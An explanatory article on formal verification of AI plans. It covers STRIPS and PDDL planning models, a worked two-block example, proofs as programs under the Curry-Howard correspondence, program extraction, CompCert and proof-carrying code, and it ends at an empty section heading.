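# Formal verification of AI plans: plans as proofs, proofs as programs, and what a checked proof guarantees

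## What is being verified when an AI plan is verified?

Formal verification of AI plans uses computer-checked mathematical proof to establish that a plan meets a stated requirement. A plan is a sequence of actions meant to lead from an initial state to a goal, or a program with branches and loops that produces such a sequence. It may come from a search algorithm, a language model or a trained controller. The field takes its precise descriptions of actions and goals from automated planning, a part of AI research since about 1970, and its proof assistants from logic and programming-language theory. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq, Agda or Isabelle, is software that checks proofs of mathematical statements written in it. In several of these systems a proof is also a program, so a checked proof about a plan can sometimes run as the plan.

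When someone reports having "verified a plan", the phrase can mean several quite different things. Telling them apart takes some vocabulary from planning.

### States, actions and whatever goes unmentioned

Most of this work builds on classical planning, where every action has a predictable result and the planner knows the full current state. A state is a set of facts, such as "block a is on the table". An action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, write the rule for applying an action *a* in a state *s* as

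s′ = (s \ Eff⁻(a)) ∪ Eff⁺(a)

An action changes the old state into the next one by removing the facts it makes false, then adding the facts it makes true. If a precondition fails, the next state is undefined. A plan solves a problem when each action in turn has a defined result and the final state satisfies the goal.

This scheme goes back to *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), which described a problem solver for a robot that had to navigate and rearrange objects. An earlier system by Cordell Green expressed planning entirely as theorem proving, and it needed special axioms for everything an action left unchanged, such as the fact that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. To avoid this difficulty, known as the frame problem, Nilsson and Fikes listed only the facts that an action changes and assumed that all the others persist. This convention, now called the STRIPS assumption,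 saves a great deal of work, but if the modeller forgets a side effect, the plan is verified as if that side effect did not exist.

Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, introduced the Planning Domain Definition Language for a planning competition, and it became the field's common notation. They meant it to express the "physics" of a domain, without advice on how to search for a plan. Fox and Long (2003), in *PDDL2.1*, explain that the language separates the domain description from the problem description. The domain description contains the predicates and the actions, with variables in place of particular objects. The problem description names the objects, the initial state and the goal. The same domain description can therefore be used for any number of problems.

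The initial state in PDDL is a list of true facts, and under the closed-world assumption, any fact missing from the list counts as false. *Grounding Predicates through Actions* (2021) contrasts this with an open-world reading, in which a missing fact is unknown. The difference matters most when an action requires some fact to be false. Under the closed-world assumption, that requirement is met whenever the fact isn't listed, even if nobody checked whether it was true.

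### Two blocks on a table

Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick (2020), in *Proof-Carrying Plans*, use a deliberately tiny example from the "blocks world", a toy domain that planning researchers have used for decades. Two blocks, a and b, lie on a table with nothing on top of them. A robot hand is empty. The goal is to have a on b. Two actions are enough:

| Action | Preconditions | Facts removed | Facts added |
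|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x from the table | handEmpty, onTable(x), clear(x) | handEmpty, onTable(x) | holding(x) |
| Put x on y | x ≠ y, holding(x), clear(y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), handEmpty |

The plan is "pick up a, put a on b". It starts from the state

s₀ = {onTable(a), onTable(b), clear(a), clear(b), handEmpty}.

All three preconditions for picking up a are in s₀. Removing handEmpty and onTable(a) and adding holding(a) gives

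s₁ = {onTable(b), clear(a), clear(b), holding(a)}.

Now a and b are different blocks, the hand holds a, and b is clear, so the second action can go ahead. It removes holding(a) and clear(b), and adds on(a, b) and handEmpty:

s₂ = {onTable(b), clear(a), on(a, b), handEmpty}.

The goal fact on(a, b) is in s₂, so the plan works. The fact onTable(b) still holds after both steps because it appears in neither action, and STRIPS assumes that an action leaves such facts unchanged. Hill and colleagues write out the same run as a proof in Agda.

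A plan can fail this test in two ways. "Put a on b, pick up a" fails at its first action because the hand holds nothing in s₀. "Pick up a" can be executed but doesn't reach the goal. With more blocks, the preconditions also restrict the order of moves. *Proof-Carrying Plans*, an earlier paper by Schwaab, Komendantskaya and colleagues with the same main title, gives a plan for building the tower a on b on c that moves b first. If the robot put a on b first, b would no longer be clear and the hand could not pick it up.

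Even a model this small is easy to get wrong. Picking up block a does not remove clear(a), so the block in the hand still counts as clear in s₁. Without the condition x ≠ y, the action "put a on a" would be applicable, and a plan-checking program would accept a plan that put block a on itself.

The notation can also be ambiguous. Hill and colleagues take an action that moves a vehicle between two locations and apply it to a car going from the museum to the museum. Its effects both remove and add the fact that the car is at the museum. They report that in some planners the car is then at the museum and in others it is not. Their own system rejects the action as inconsistent. *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, by Abdulaziz and Lammich, defines PDDL's core in Isabelle so that deletions happen before additions, which leaves the car at the museum. Either choice is defensible, but a proof about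 a plan has to fix one of them, and the program that executes the plan has to follow the same one.

### Five things that can be checked

Each check compares something with a specification, a formal statement of what it should satisfy. For the two-block plan, the specification is that each action is applicable when its turn comes and that on(a, b) holds at the end. Hill and colleagues distinguish between verifying domain models, planning algorithms and individual plans. The list should also include policies, since many systems choose their actions as they go, and executions, since all systems eventually have to act.

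Verifying the domain model means checking whether it fits the world it describes. Modellers can test it against what experts expect, or prove general properties of it. In the two-block domain, for example, one can prove that no sequence of actions from s₀ leads to a state where the hand is both empty and holding a block. Such a proof misses every error that leaves the model consistent, such as failing to account for block a being too heavy for the gripper. Fox and Long concede that any model of a physical system simplifies, so some mismatch is normal and matters only if it affects the plan. The risk grows when a language model writes the description. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites one benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL had the right meaning.

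A proof about a planning algorithm covers every plan the algorithm will ever return. In 2020, Hill and colleagues observed that nobody had fully verified a mainstream planner, and they pointed to the complexity of programs written mainly for speed. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a planner built in Lean, with proofs that each plan it returns is valid and, up to a very large cost bound, that no other plan has a lower cost. It solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, while Scorpion, a leading planner without such proofs, solved 221. The proofs do not cover a report that no plan exists, or plans written by a different system. They also do not rule out errors in the input, so if the problem description is wrong, the planner returns an optimal plan for the wrong problem.

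**A single plan.** A validator is a program that checks whether a plan solves a given problem, regardless of how the plan was produced. Ghallab and colleagues supplied a simple one with PDDL in 1998. Abdulaziz and Lammich proved in Isabelle that their validator accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan meets the formal definition of a solution. A validator still takes the domain model as given, and its result holds only for the initial state specified in the problem. The approved plan "pick up a, put a on b" would fail if b started on top of a, because a would not be clear.

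A **policy** is a rule that chooses an action from the current state, and it may be a trained neural network. For the two blocks, a hand-written policy could pick up a if the hand is empty and a is clear and on the table, and put a on b if the hand holds a and b is clear. This succeeds from s₀ and from s₁. From the state with b on a, neither condition applies and the robot does nothing. A claim about a policy therefore has to specify the states it covers, and a proof of the claim doesn't apply to any others. If the specification only forbids certain bad states, a policy that never acts can satisfy it. A proof about the policy's choices also doesn't rule out a camera error that gives the policy the wrong state.

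Verification can apply to a plan's execution. Nilsson and Fikes distinguished applying an operator to a model during planning from running the routine that makes the robot move. A runtime monitor checks each action as it comes up during execution and blocks those that break the specification. Dantas and colleagues note that such checks suit plans that an agent makes up as it goes, but cannot cover actions the agent has not yet generated. Checking the record after the task is over can cover everything that happened, but it comes too late to prevent any of it.

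The Spanner domain shows the monitor's weakness. A worker walks along a one-way path to a gate, where there are loose nuts to tighten. Spanners lie along the path, and each one works only once. Suppose there are exactly as many spanners as nuts, and the worker walks past one without picking it up. The task is now impossible, but a monitor that checks only preconditions allows this because the preconditions for walking hold. No precondition fails until the worker is at the gate, one spanner short. A check of the whole plan before departure would have caught the mistake, but it could not have detected a spanner that broke along the way, which a monitor with the right sensor could.

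### What a proof adds to a test

A test runs a system on chosen cases, while a proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including cases nobody has thought of. Pereira and colleagues illustrate this with the statement that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. One short theorem proves this for infinitely many values, which no finite set of tests can do.

A proof assistant represents such a proof as a proof object, which is the argument written out as data in small steps. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, checks the steps and accepts or rejects the object. The check does not depend on who or what found the proof, so even a language model with a poor record for honesty or accuracy can supply one. People need to trust only the kernel, the axioms the proof uses, and the human judgement that the theorem is the one they wanted.

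Generalized plans show how verification differs from testing. A generalized plan is one program that produces a plan for every instance of a domain. In the Spanner domain, for example, the program could have the agent walk to the gate, pick up every spanner on the way, and then use a fresh one on each nut. In earlier work, Stein and other researchers had language models write such programs in Python, and the programs solved every test problem in 14 domains. The tests couldn't show whether the programs would solve all the other problems, so the researchers had to analyse them by hand to find out. In newer work by Stein and colleagues, a language model writes the program in Lean, together with a proof that the program's plan is applicable from start to finish and reaches the goal for every initial state and goal that satisfy the domain's constraints. Lean's kernel accepted such proofs for 12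 of 13 domains.

The theorem needs the phrase "that satisfy the domain's constraints" to be true. In Spanner, the constraints must ensure, among other things, that there are enough spanners, since otherwise some instances have no solution. PDDL cannot express such constraints. Stein and colleagues point out that in much of the planning literature they exist only implicitly, in a fixed collection of problems or in the code that generates the problems. Implicit constraints are enough for testing, but a proof requires stating them explicitly.

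Stating such assumptions can be useful in itself. LeanPlan relies on several, for instance that no block has two others directly on top of it, and it checks them on each new task before it searches. These checks exposed a mistake in the training set of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The initial state of one task placed a robot on a tile and also listed that tile as clear, so a second robot could drive onto it. The file was valid PDDL, and the organisers have since corrected it.

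A guarantee about a plan is therefore always conditional: *if the model and the assumptions hold, then the behaviour satisfies the specification.* For the two blocks, the conditions are that the blocks and the hand start out as s₀ describes, that picking up and putting down change exactly the facts listed for them, and that nothing else disturbs the scene meanwhile. The conclusion is that a ends up on b. A proof assistant can check that the conclusion follows from the conditions, but someone has to observe a real gripper to find out whether it drops one block in fifty.

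## How can a proof be a program?

In Lean, Rocq and Agda, a proof object is an expression in a programming language, so it can be run. A constructive proof that something exists must include a method for producing it, so a constructive proof that every solvable blocks-world problem has a plan contains a method for finding the plans. Proofs in ordinary mathematics don't have to include such a method, and some give no result when run.

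### What counts as a proof

L. E. J. Brouwer founded intuitionism, a school of mathematics that accepts a statement only when someone has a construction that proves it. In the 1920s and 1930s, Arend Heyting and Andrei Kolmogorov developed this idea into what logicians now call the Brouwer-Heyting-Kolmogorov interpretation, which explains each logical word by what a proof of a statement using it must contain.

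A proof of "A and B" is a proof of A together with a proof of B. A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of them, with a note of which one. A proof of "A implies B" is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "for every x, B(x)" is a method that takes any x and returns a proof of B(x). A proof of "there exists an x such that B(x)" is a particular x, called the witness, together with a proof that B holds for it. A contradiction has no proof, and "not A" means that A implies a contradiction.

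The requirements for proving "or" and "there exists" are stricter here than in everyday mathematics. *Propositions as Types* (Wadler, 2015) illustrates the difference with Gilbert and Sullivan's *The Gondoliers*, in which Casilda learns that she is married to one of two gondoliers, but nobody can tell her which. An intuitionist would not accept that she is married to one or the other until someone identified the husband.

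Programmers have their own classification, in which every piece of data has a type, such as "whole number" or "list of names". The types line up with the logical words:

| Proposition | Type | A value of that type |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | pair, A × B | a value of A and a value of B |
| A or B | tagged choice, A + B | a value of A tagged "left", or a value of B tagged "right" |
| A implies B | function, A → B | a program that takes a value of A and returns a value of B |
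| for every x in A, B(x) | dependent function, Π(x : A) B(x) | a program that takes any x in A and returns a value of B(x) |
| there exists x in A with B(x) | dependent pair, Σ(x : A) B(x) | some x in A, with a value of B(x) |
| contradiction | empty type | none |

Dependent functions and dependent pairs use dependent types, which are types that mention values. For example, "n = 4" is the type of proofs that n is 4, and it has a value only if n is 4. Most programming languages lack dependent types, which make it possible for a type to state a full specification.

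This match between propositions and types, and between proofs and programs, is the Curry-Howard correspondence. Haskell Curry noticed in 1934 that reading the arrow in a function's type as "implies" always gives a provable proposition. Howard (1969) extended the match to "and", "or" and arithmetic in *The formulae-as-types notion of construction*, which circulated privately until it was published in 1980. He showed that every derivation in the logic can be turned into a program of the matching type, and vice versa. A proof assistant can therefore check whether a proof proves A by checking whether the corresponding program has type A.

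In the type theory of *Constructive Mathematics and Computer Programming* (Martin-Löf, 1982), the formula a ∈ A can mean that a is an element of the set A, a proof of the proposition A, or a program for the task A. Martin-Löf had developed the theory for philosophical reasons, to clarify intuitionistic mathematics, and then found that it would serve equally well as a programming language.

### Simplifying a proof runs the program

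Wadler works through a very small case. "B and A" implies "A and B", and the proof is a function that swaps the two halves of a pair:

swap = λz. (second z, first z)

Here λz means "the function that takes z and returns what follows". Suppose x is a proof of A and y is a proof of B. Then (x, y) proves "A and B" directly. A more roundabout proof first pairs them as (y, x), which proves "B and A", and then applies the implication. That proof simplifies in two stages:

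swap (y, x)
→ (second (y, x), first (y, x))
→ (x, y)

For a logician, these steps remove a detour through "B and A" and an implication, neither of which the proof needed. Gerhard Gentzen studied such simplifications in 1935 to show that logic is consistent. A programmer would see in them a function call, in which the computer substitutes the argument for z and then takes the pair apart. Each step preserves the type, so the final value is still a proof of "A and B". Simplifying a proof makes it more direct but can also make it longer, because substitution copies the argument wherever the variable appears.

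### A theorem about halving, run on 5

Proofs by induction turn into recursive programs, which call themselves on smaller inputs. To prove P(n) for every natural number n, one proves P(0) and shows how to get from P(k) to P(k + 1). In constructive terms, this means supplying a proof F of P(0) and a function G that takes k and a proof of P(k) and returns a proof of P(k + 1). Howard combines them with an operator R, which obeys two rules:

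R(0) = F
R(k + 1) = G(k, R(k))

Take the theorem that for every natural number n there is an m such that n = 2m or n = 2m + 1. As a type, it is

Π(n : ℕ) Σ(m : ℕ) (n = 2m) + (n = 2m + 1).

The proof starts at n = 0, where m = 0 works because 0 = 2·0. Now suppose the theorem holds for k, with some m. If k = 2m, then k + 1 = 2m + 1, so the same m works for k + 1, which is odd. If k = 2m + 1, then k + 1 = 2m + 2 = 2(m + 1), so m + 1 works and k + 1 is even. With the tags "even" and "odd" in place of "left" and "right", the proof is this term:

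```
half(0)     = (0, even(z))
half(k + 1) = case half(k) of
                (m, even(p))  →  (m, odd(s(p)))
                (m, odd(q))   →  (m + 1, even(t(q)))
```

Here z is the proof that 0 = 2·0, and s takes a proof that k = 2m and adds one to both sides of the equation. Similarly, t takes a proof that k = 2m + 1, adds one to both sides, and regroups 2m + 2 as 2(m + 1). In Howard's notation, F is the line for half(0) and G is the case analysis.

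To run the term on 5, the computer needs half(4), for which it needs half(3), and so on down to half(0). The answers then come back up:

| n | m | Tag | Equation proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | even | 0 = 2·0 |
| 1 | 0 | odd | 1 = 2·0 + 1 |
| 2 | 1 | even | 2 = 2·1 |
| 3 | 1 | odd | 3 = 2·1 + 1 |
| 4 | 2 | even | 4 = 2·2 |
| 5 | 2 | odd | 5 = 2·2 + 1 |

The result is m = 2 with the tag "odd", and a proof that 5 = 2·2 + 1. The proof has become a program that divides by two and finds the remainder. No program of this type can return a wrong answer. For example, a program that returned m = 3 and "even" for the input 5 would need a proof that 5 = 6.

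A different proof of the theorem gives a different program. The induction could go up two numbers at a time, since adding 2 to n adds 1 to m and doesn't change the tag. The Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions* contains a function that halves numbers this way, though without the tag. Given 5, it calls itself on 3 and then on 1, and returns 2 in fewer steps than going one number at a time would take. Both proofs establish the same fact, but the second gives a faster program, which is a reason to prefer it for someone who plans to run it.

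*Implementing Mathematics with The Nuprl Proof Development System* (Constable, Allen and colleagues, 1985) describes a system built at Cornell University that extracts programs from proofs and runs them. One example is the theorem that every non-negative integer x has an integer square root, an integer y with y² ≤ x < (y + 1)². The proof takes the root of x − 1 and tests whether it still works for x. For instance, the root of 8 is 2, but 9 is not less than 3², so the root of 9 is 3.

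They also proved that any two integers x and y are either equal or differ by some nonzero z, with x + z = y. The program extracted from the proof returned the tag for "equal" when given 7 and 7, and the other tag with the witness 10 − 7 when given 7 and 10. Nuprl computes only as much as it needs to, so it did not do the subtraction until a further request, which produced 3.

### Why the program has to stop

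Suppose a proof assistant accepted every recursive definition whose types matched. Someone could then define

bad(n) = bad(n)

and declare that its type is "for every n, there is an m with n = 2m". The types do match, because the right-hand side has the declared type if the left-hand side does. So bad(1) would count as a proof that 1 is even. The same trick works for any type, including the empty one, and a value of the empty type proves everything. Running bad(1) would never produce an m, but a proof assistant that looked only at the types would already have accepted the theorem. In logical terms, the definition is the circular argument "P is true because P is true".

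Howard's system excludes such definitions. Howard proved that every term in it reduces to a finished form, which no rule can simplify further, and that no finished form proves an equation between two different numbers. The system therefore has no proof of 0 = 1, since any such proof would reduce to a finished one. This argument for the logic's consistency depends on every program stopping.

Lean permits recursion but requires a reason why it is safe. The simplest reason is that each recursive call takes a smaller part of the input, as when half(k + 1) calls half(k). If the input does not shrink, the author can supply a quantity that gets smaller at every call, such as the distance between a position in a list and the end of the list. Lean can often find the reason by itself, but it can also reject a function that does stop. For example, the Lean Language Reference has a countdown function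 that passes the check when it treats 0 and n′ + 1 as separate cases of n, but fails when it tests whether n equals 0 and then subtracts 1.

Programmers who don't want to prove that a Lean function stops can mark it "partial". Lean then requires evidence that the return type has at least one value, so a partial function can't serve as a proof of a contradiction. But programmers can't prove much about how the function behaves, because the kernel can't use its definition. A plan with a loop, written as an ordinary Lean function, needs a proof that the loop ends.

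Some type definitions are also dangerous, even without recursive functions. Kyle Miller gave an example on the Lean community's chat, in reply to a question by nrs (2024), in *What does `unsafe` imply?*. In his example, each value of a type called Bad wraps a function from Bad to the empty type. A function f unwraps a value of Bad and applies the function inside to that same value. Then f itself goes from Bad to the empty type, so f can be wrapped as a value of Bad. Applying f to that value gives a value of the empty type, although no function is defined recursively. Lean rejects the definition of Bad for this reason.

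Wadler points out that a typed language without general recursion guarantees that every program halts, but cannot express some functions that a computer could calculate.

### What excluded middle changes

The law of excluded middle holds that for every proposition A, either A or not A. Classical mathematics uses it freely. A well-known example is the proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Consider √2^√2, which is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, then √2 and √2 are the numbers wanted. If it is irrational, take √2^√2 as the base and √2 as the exponent:

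(√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2·√2) = √2² = 2,

which is rational. So a suitable pair exists in either case, but the proof leaves open which pair it is.

Written as a program, the proof would begin with a case analysis on "√2^√2 is rational or it is not". To choose a branch, the computer needs a tag. Excluded middle enters the proof as an axiom, and no rule exists for computing a tag from it, so the program stops there without an answer. In constructive logic this cannot happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic*, one can always transform an intuitionistic proof of a closed statement "A or B" into a proof of A or a proof of B, and the same goes for existence statements and their witnesses. ("Closed" means that the statement has no unspecified variables.)

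A much harder theorem, proved by Gelfond and Schneider in the 1930s, settles this case by showing that √2^√2 is irrational. An easy constructive proof uses different numbers. Raising √2 to the power log₂ 9 gives 3, and log₂ 9 is irrational because if it were a fraction p/q, then 2^p, which is even, would equal 9^q, which is odd.

Constructive mathematicians can prove "A or not A" for many particular propositions, and the proofs are useful programs. Constable and colleagues compare two versions of the statement that every integer is either a perfect square or not. With the constructive "or", the proof computes the integer square root, squares it and compares the result with the original integer, so the extracted program can determine whether an integer is a square. The proof with the classical "or", which they define as "not both not A and not not A", takes a few lines of pure logic and contains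 no such program. A constructive proof of excluded middle for all propositions would be a program that could settle any mathematical question. It could determine whether any given program halts, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do that.

Classical proofs do correspond to programs, but unusual ones. About twenty years after Howard's notes, Timothy Griffin found that a principle of classical logic corresponds to call/cc, an operation in the programming language Scheme that lets a program jump back to an earlier point and continue differently. With call/cc, a program for excluded middle can first answer "not A". If another part of the program later supplies a proof of A, the program jumps back and answers "A" instead. Because the answer can change, it doesn't much help someone who wants to know which pair of numbers works.

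### Realizability

In the 1940s, the logician Stephen Kleene defined precisely when a program "realizes" a statement of arithmetic, meaning that it does what the statement requires. Any program realizes a true equation between numbers, and none realizes a false one. The other clauses of the definition follow the constructive reading of the logical words, with programs in place of proofs. To realize "A or B", a program has to produce a tag that names A or B, and something that realizes the one named. To realize "for every n, B(n)", it has to turn each number n into something that realizes B(n). To realize "there exists an n such that B(n)", it has to produce a number n and something that realizes B(n).

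Unlike a proof term under Curry-Howard, a realizer need not include any evidence that it works. A program that returns the right m and the right tag for every n realizes the halving theorem even if nobody has proved that it does. A proof assistant can check a proof term by checking its type, but no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program realizes a given statement.

Every theorem of constructive arithmetic has a realizer that can be built from its proof. With excluded middle, some theorems have no realizer, and others have one that the proof does not identify. The classical theorem "every program either halts or does not" has no realizer, because a realizer would solve the halting problem. A realizer for "√2^√2 is rational or it is not" does exist, and it needs only the correct tag and, if the number is rational, the fraction. The classical proof does not show which tag is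 correct, and finding out takes further mathematics, such as Gelfond and Schneider's theorem. Similarly, a classical proof that a plan exists may not give a robot a plan to carry out.

### Keeping propositions apart from data

When half(5) runs, it builds a proof of an equation at every step, and none of these proofs affects m or the tag. In a larger program, this work could take up most of the running time. Lean and Rocq avoid this work by putting propositions in a separate class of types, Prop, and keeping data such as numbers, lists and tags outside it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Propositions*, any two proofs of the same proposition are interchangeable in Lean, the compiler removes all proofs from the finished program, and with narrow exceptions a program cannot take data out of a proof. Rocq also removes proofs in Prop when it generates runnable code. It doesn't treat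 them as interchangeable by default, but the Rocq manual describes a stricter class, SProp, in which they are.

Lean bans programs from taking data out of proofs because the compiler removes the proofs. If a program could branch on which side of an "or" some proof had established, the tag it needed would be missing at run time. The halving theorem, stated in Lean with the ordinary "there exists" and "or", therefore gives a program neither the 2 nor the "odd". Both are inside a proof, and as Imperial College London's *The axiom of choice* explains, Lean keeps no record of how a statement in Prop was proved. To get the program, an author has to state the result as a number and a tag, both as data, with a proof about them attached, so that the compiler removes only the proof.

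Removing a proof can also remove useful information. Constable and colleagues consider functions on the integers that equal zero somewhere. A program given such a function and a proof that it has a zero can read the zero off the proof. Nuprl also has a type that hides the proof, and a program given only the function has to try one integer after another. The search must end, because the hidden proof guarantees that a zero exists. The same search would work if the hidden proof were classical, since the program never uses the proof's contents. A classical existence proof can therefore lead to a program, though possibly a very slow one, when a computer can test each candidate. Nobody has a general test for irrationality, so this method doesn't help with √2^√2.

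This is also why classical axioms in a correctness proof don't affect the compiled program. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* gives the example of a function, nextOdd, that returns its input k if k is odd and k + 1 otherwise. Its type requires the result to be an odd number equal to k or k + 1, so the definition includes a proof of this. Lean's automation generated that proof using three axioms, including classical choice. The function still compiles, and it returns 5 for both 4 and 5. The compiled code consists of a test and an addition, and the axioms appear only in the proof, which the compiler discards.

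An axiom that has to produce data is different. Given only the fact that a type has a value, Lean's choice axiom supplies one without a method for calculating it. Lean's *Axioms and Computation* explains that users must mark any definition that gets its data this way as "noncomputable". Martin-Löf, by contrast, proves a form of the axiom of choice as an ordinary program. Given a proof that every x has a suitable y, the program extracts the y for each x. This works because proofs in Martin-Löf's system give access to the witness y, whereas proofs in Lean's Prop do not.

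Lean's kernel has no rules for simplifying classical axioms, so they can block computation there. *Axioms and Computation* gives an example of an expression that the kernel cannot reduce to a number because it uses an axiom about when functions are equal. The compiled version ignores the axiom and returns 0, but relying on that result also means relying on the compiler.

The guarantee that nextOdd returns an odd number still depends on the axioms, even though the running code doesn't. If someone adds a false axiom, Lean will accept a proof that 2 = 5 or a proof of a false claim about a program. The command "#print axioms" lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems. Rocq has a similar command, Print Assumptions, as *Can you prove that a proof doesn't use a specific axiom?* (2026) notes. The list can show that a proof uses classical choice,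 which matters more if the reader wants to run the proof than if they only want to believe the theorem.

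## What does the correspondence give for the correctness of real programs?

Programmers can use a proof assistant to get a correct program in three ways. They can prove constructively that every input has a suitable output, and extract a program from the proof. They can give a program a type that contains its whole specification, so that it passes the type checker only if it is correct. Or they can write an ordinary program and prove separately that it meets its specification. All three depend on the specification being right, which takes some care even for sorting a list of numbers.

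### Sorting a list

A list is sorted if no element is larger than the one after it. It might seem enough, then, to ask for a function of the type

Π(l : List ℕ) Σ(r : List ℕ) Sorted(r),

which takes any list l and returns a list r with a proof that r is sorted. But the following function has that type:

sort(l) = ([], e)

Here [] is the empty list, and e is a proof that it is sorted. The proof is easy because the empty list has no two elements that could be out of order. Given [3, 1, 2], the function returns []. A proof assistant correctly accepts this function because its type requires only that the result be a sorted list.

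The missing condition is that r must be a permutation of l, meaning that every number occurs exactly as often in r as in l. Weaker conditions don't work. If r only has to be as long as l, the function can return [0, 0, 0]. If r only has to contain the same numbers, the function can turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. The full specification is

Sorted(r) ∧ Perm(l, r),

and for each l, exactly one r satisfies it. It still puts no limit on the running time. A program that tried every ordering of the list until it found a sorted one would be correct, but a list of 20 numbers can have more than 10¹⁸ orderings.

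To extract a sorting program, one proves that for every list l there is a list r that meets the specification. The proof can use induction on l, starting from the empty list, which is already sorted. If r is a sorted permutation of l, then inserting x into r before the first element at least as large as x, or at the end if there is none, gives a sorted permutation of the list x followed by l. The program extracted from this proof is insertion sort. On [3, 1, 2] it starts from the back of the list and produces [], [2], [1, 2] and finally [1, 2, 3]. Another proof of the same theorem splits the list in half, sorts both halves and merges them, and its program is merge sort. For 1,000 numbers, merge sort needs fewer than 10,000 comparisons, while insertion sort can need 499,500.

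With a specification type, the author writes the algorithm directly but declares that it returns a list r with a proof of Sorted(r) ∧ Perm(l, r). In Lean, a theorem meant for extraction has to take this form too, as with the halving theorem. The two approaches then differ mainly in whether the author thinks about the proof and gets an algorithm from it, or thinks about the algorithm and fills in the proofs.

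We can prove correctness as a separate theorem about sort, which is an ordinary function from lists to lists. The theorem is that Sorted(sort(l)) and Perm(l, sort(l)) hold for every list l. For insertion sort, the proof needs two lemmas about inserting x into a sorted list. The new list is sorted, and it is a permutation of x followed by the old list.

With a specification type, the function cannot compile without a proof, and everyone who calls the function receives that proof. However, the proofs clutter the code, and many changes to the algorithm require repairs to the proofs before the code compiles again. A separate theorem keeps the code readable and lets people add more theorems later. They can also prove theorems about existing software in another language, if they have a faithful translation of it. But the function compiles even if nobody proves the theorem.

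### Extraction in Rocq

Christine Paulin-Mohring developed program extraction for Rocq in the late 1980s, and Pierre Letouzey redesigned it in the early 2000s. Extraction drops the types in a proof term along with the proofs in Prop, so a list paired with a proof that it is sorted becomes just a list. In OCaml, one of the languages that Rocq can produce, the insertion step comes out roughly like this:

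```
let rec insert x r = match r with
  | [] -> [x]
  | y :: t -> if x <= y then x :: r else y :: insert x t
```

Nothing in this code shows that it came from a proof. Some Rocq terms have types that OCaml cannot express. For these, Letouzey's version inserts casts that turn off OCaml's type checking at that point.

Anyone who runs the extracted OCaml program has to trust more than Rocq's kernel. The extraction program, the OCaml compiler and its runtime system could all contain mistakes. Users can also tell Rocq to replace its own slow but unlimited numbers with OCaml's machine integers, which overflow. Extraction also removes proofs of preconditions. For example, a search function in Rocq might require a proof that its input list is sorted. The extracted version doesn't require one, so handwritten OCaml code can call it on an unsorted list and get a wrong answer.

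The best-known program built this way is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues have developed since the mid-2000s. It translates C into assembly code through a series of intermediate languages. The developers defined in Rocq how programs in each language behave, and wrote most of the translation passes as Rocq functions. For each pass they proved a separate theorem, usually by showing that the translated program can match every step of the original with steps that have the same visible effects. Together, these theorems guarantee that if CompCert produces assembly code for a C program with no undefined behaviour, the code does only what the C program allows. Rocq then extracts the compiler to OCaml from the functions the developers wrote, not from a proof that every C program has an assembly equivalent.

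CompCert's developers didn't verify every part of the compiler directly. Register allocation decides which variables share a processor register, and finding a good assignment is hard. CompCert uses unverified OCaml code to search for one, then runs a verified checker on the result. If the checker finds, for example, that two variables in use at the same time would overwrite each other, compilation stops with an error. The correctness theorem permits such errors, and even a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, so only running CompCert on real programs can show that it is useful.

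Anyone who relies on a program compiled with CompCert must still trust the formal definitions of C and assembly code, the extraction step, the OCaml compiler, and the assembler and linker that turn CompCert's output into an executable.

### Proof-carrying code

In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, a way to run machine code safely without trusting its author or the compiler that produced it. Their example was the packet filter, a small program that users load into an operating system to pick out the network packets an application needs. A faulty filter could read or overwrite the system's own memory. Operating systems usually prevented this by interpreting the filter or checking its memory accesses as it ran, which slowed it down.

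Proof-carrying code moves the work to the producer of the filter:

1. The operating system's developers publish a safety policy. A simplified policy might allow a filter to read only bytes 0 to n − 1 of a packet with n bytes, and guarantee that n is at least 64.
2. The producer writes the filter in machine code.
3. A program goes through the code instruction by instruction and computes a verification condition, a formula whose truth guarantees that every run of the code obeys the policy.
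4. The producer finds a proof of this formula and attaches it to the code.
5. The operating system computes the verification condition again from the code it has received, and a small checker tests whether the attached proof proves it. If so, the filter runs without further checks.

Suppose a filter finds a number h between 0 and 255 in the packet and then reads byte h. If the code first tests that h < n, the verification condition for the read is

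n ≥ 64 ∧ 0 ≤ h ≤ 255 ∧ h < n → 0 ≤ h < n,

for all n and h, which is easy to prove. Without the test, h < n disappears from the left-hand side, and the formula is false for n = 64 and h = 200. If an attacker removes the test on the way to the operating system, the old proof no longer fits the new condition and the checker rejects the filter. An attacker could make a change that leaves the proof valid, but then the altered code would still obey the policy. The policy covers only memory, though, and not whether the filter picks the right packets.

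Necula and Lee wrote the proofs as terms in a typed language, so under the Curry-Howard correspondence their proof checker was a type checker. It checked each filter once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those made with the other methods they tried. Hill and colleagues' "proof-carrying plans" adapt the idea to planning.

The method is practical because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A checker only tests the steps it is given, while someone looking for a proof has to choose them. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,051 takes trial and error, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. In proofs about programs, the hard part is often finding a loop invariant, a statement that holds before every pass through a loop and is strong enough to imply the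 result. Necula and Lee required code producers to supply these invariants with the code.

In practice, finding a proof takes much longer than checking it, although a short proof can require the checker to do a long calculation. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service in which a language model writes Lean proofs. When a single agent worked on a problem, the model took 86% of the running time and Lean took 9%, even though Lean also checked all the failed attempts.

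### How far AI writes programs with their proofs

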